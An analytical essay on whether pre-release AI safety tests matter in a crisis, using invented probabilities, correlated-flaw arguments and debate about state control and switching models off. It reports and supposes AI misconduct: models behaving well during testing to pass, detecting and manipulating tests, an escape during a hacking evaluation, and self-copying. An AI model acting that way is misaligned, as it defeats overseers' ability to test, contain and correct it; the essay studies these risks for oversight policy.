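The following numbers are invented. Suppose 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and a release gate catches half of them. Then 1 percent of models are dangerous and get through. Over six releases, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 6 percent. Without the gate, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11 percent.

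| Share of dangerous models the gate catches | Chance that at least one gets through in six releases | Added risk if all six skip the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 10.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 10.3% | 1.1 points |
| No gate | 11.4% | – |

Skipping a weak gate changes the risk little. The risk also depends on how long the suspension lasts. With the gate that catches half, skipping it for one of the six releases raises the risk from 5.9 to 6.8 percent, so most of the added risk comes from failing to reinstate the gate.

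A crisis might also lead to hurried training that produces more dangerous models. If their share doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the risk would be 11.4 percent even with the gate that catches half of them, the same as with no gate and a 2 percent share.

The calculation assumes that the models' flaws are independent, which is probably wrong. Developers build new models with much the same methods as earlier ones, so six models in a row may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that all six have it and a 98 percent chance that none does. Without a gate, the risk is 2 percent for the whole series. A gate that catches the flaw half the time at the first release cuts this to 1 percent, but only if the developer fixes the cause. If the developer keeps submitting models with the same flaw, one will almost certainly get through, because the gate would have to catch all six. A gate therefore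 reduces risk more when someone has to explain a failure before the next attempt.

### Do present tests catch enough to matter?

Skeptics of the takeover argument can accept the arithmetic but reply that real gates belong near the bottom of the table. A model that wanted to gain power would have a reason to behave well during testing, so the most dangerous models may be the most likely to pass. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI says it is still working towards rigorous safety cases, and in September one of its safety cases rested on a false assumption.

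A weak test can do harm if officials trust a model more because it passed. Testing itself also carries risks. The July escape happened during an evaluation of hacking skills for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. If officials rush a test through in a crisis without proper containment, it could be worse than no test.

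This objection is a strong argument against relying on today's tests alone to prevent a takeover, but a poor reason to drop them. The tests also cover other dangers, such as help with weapons or flaws that an enemy could exploit, and may be better at detecting those. Requiring tests before release slows deployment, which gives monitors and outside researchers time to notice what the tests missed. If the skeptics are right, monitoring after release matters more, although a crisis may weaken it too.

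Others argue that a crisis would make AI safer by putting it under state control. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, expected "intense pressure for government to step in" once AI mastered cyberwarfare. He thought this might help with later dangers such as biological weapons, because some rules would already be in place. A military facility could also guard a model's weights better than most companies, and an isolated network would make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

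Tighter security mostly addresses theft and escape. It offers little protection against a misaligned model that officials have deliberately connected to weapons or intelligence systems, because the model already has the access it would need to do harm. Guards and clearances also reduce the number of people who might notice something wrong. State control would be more reassuring if it included reviewers who did not report to the commander using the model.

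Officials can more easily measure how hard a model is to remove than whether it is misaligned. A department could switch off its main AI model for a day, as an exercise, and record which work stopped and how long it took to bring in a replacement. If that took hours, officials could skip a test in a crisis and still replace the model if skipping it proved to be a mistake. If it took months, they would need to know much more about the model before depending on it.
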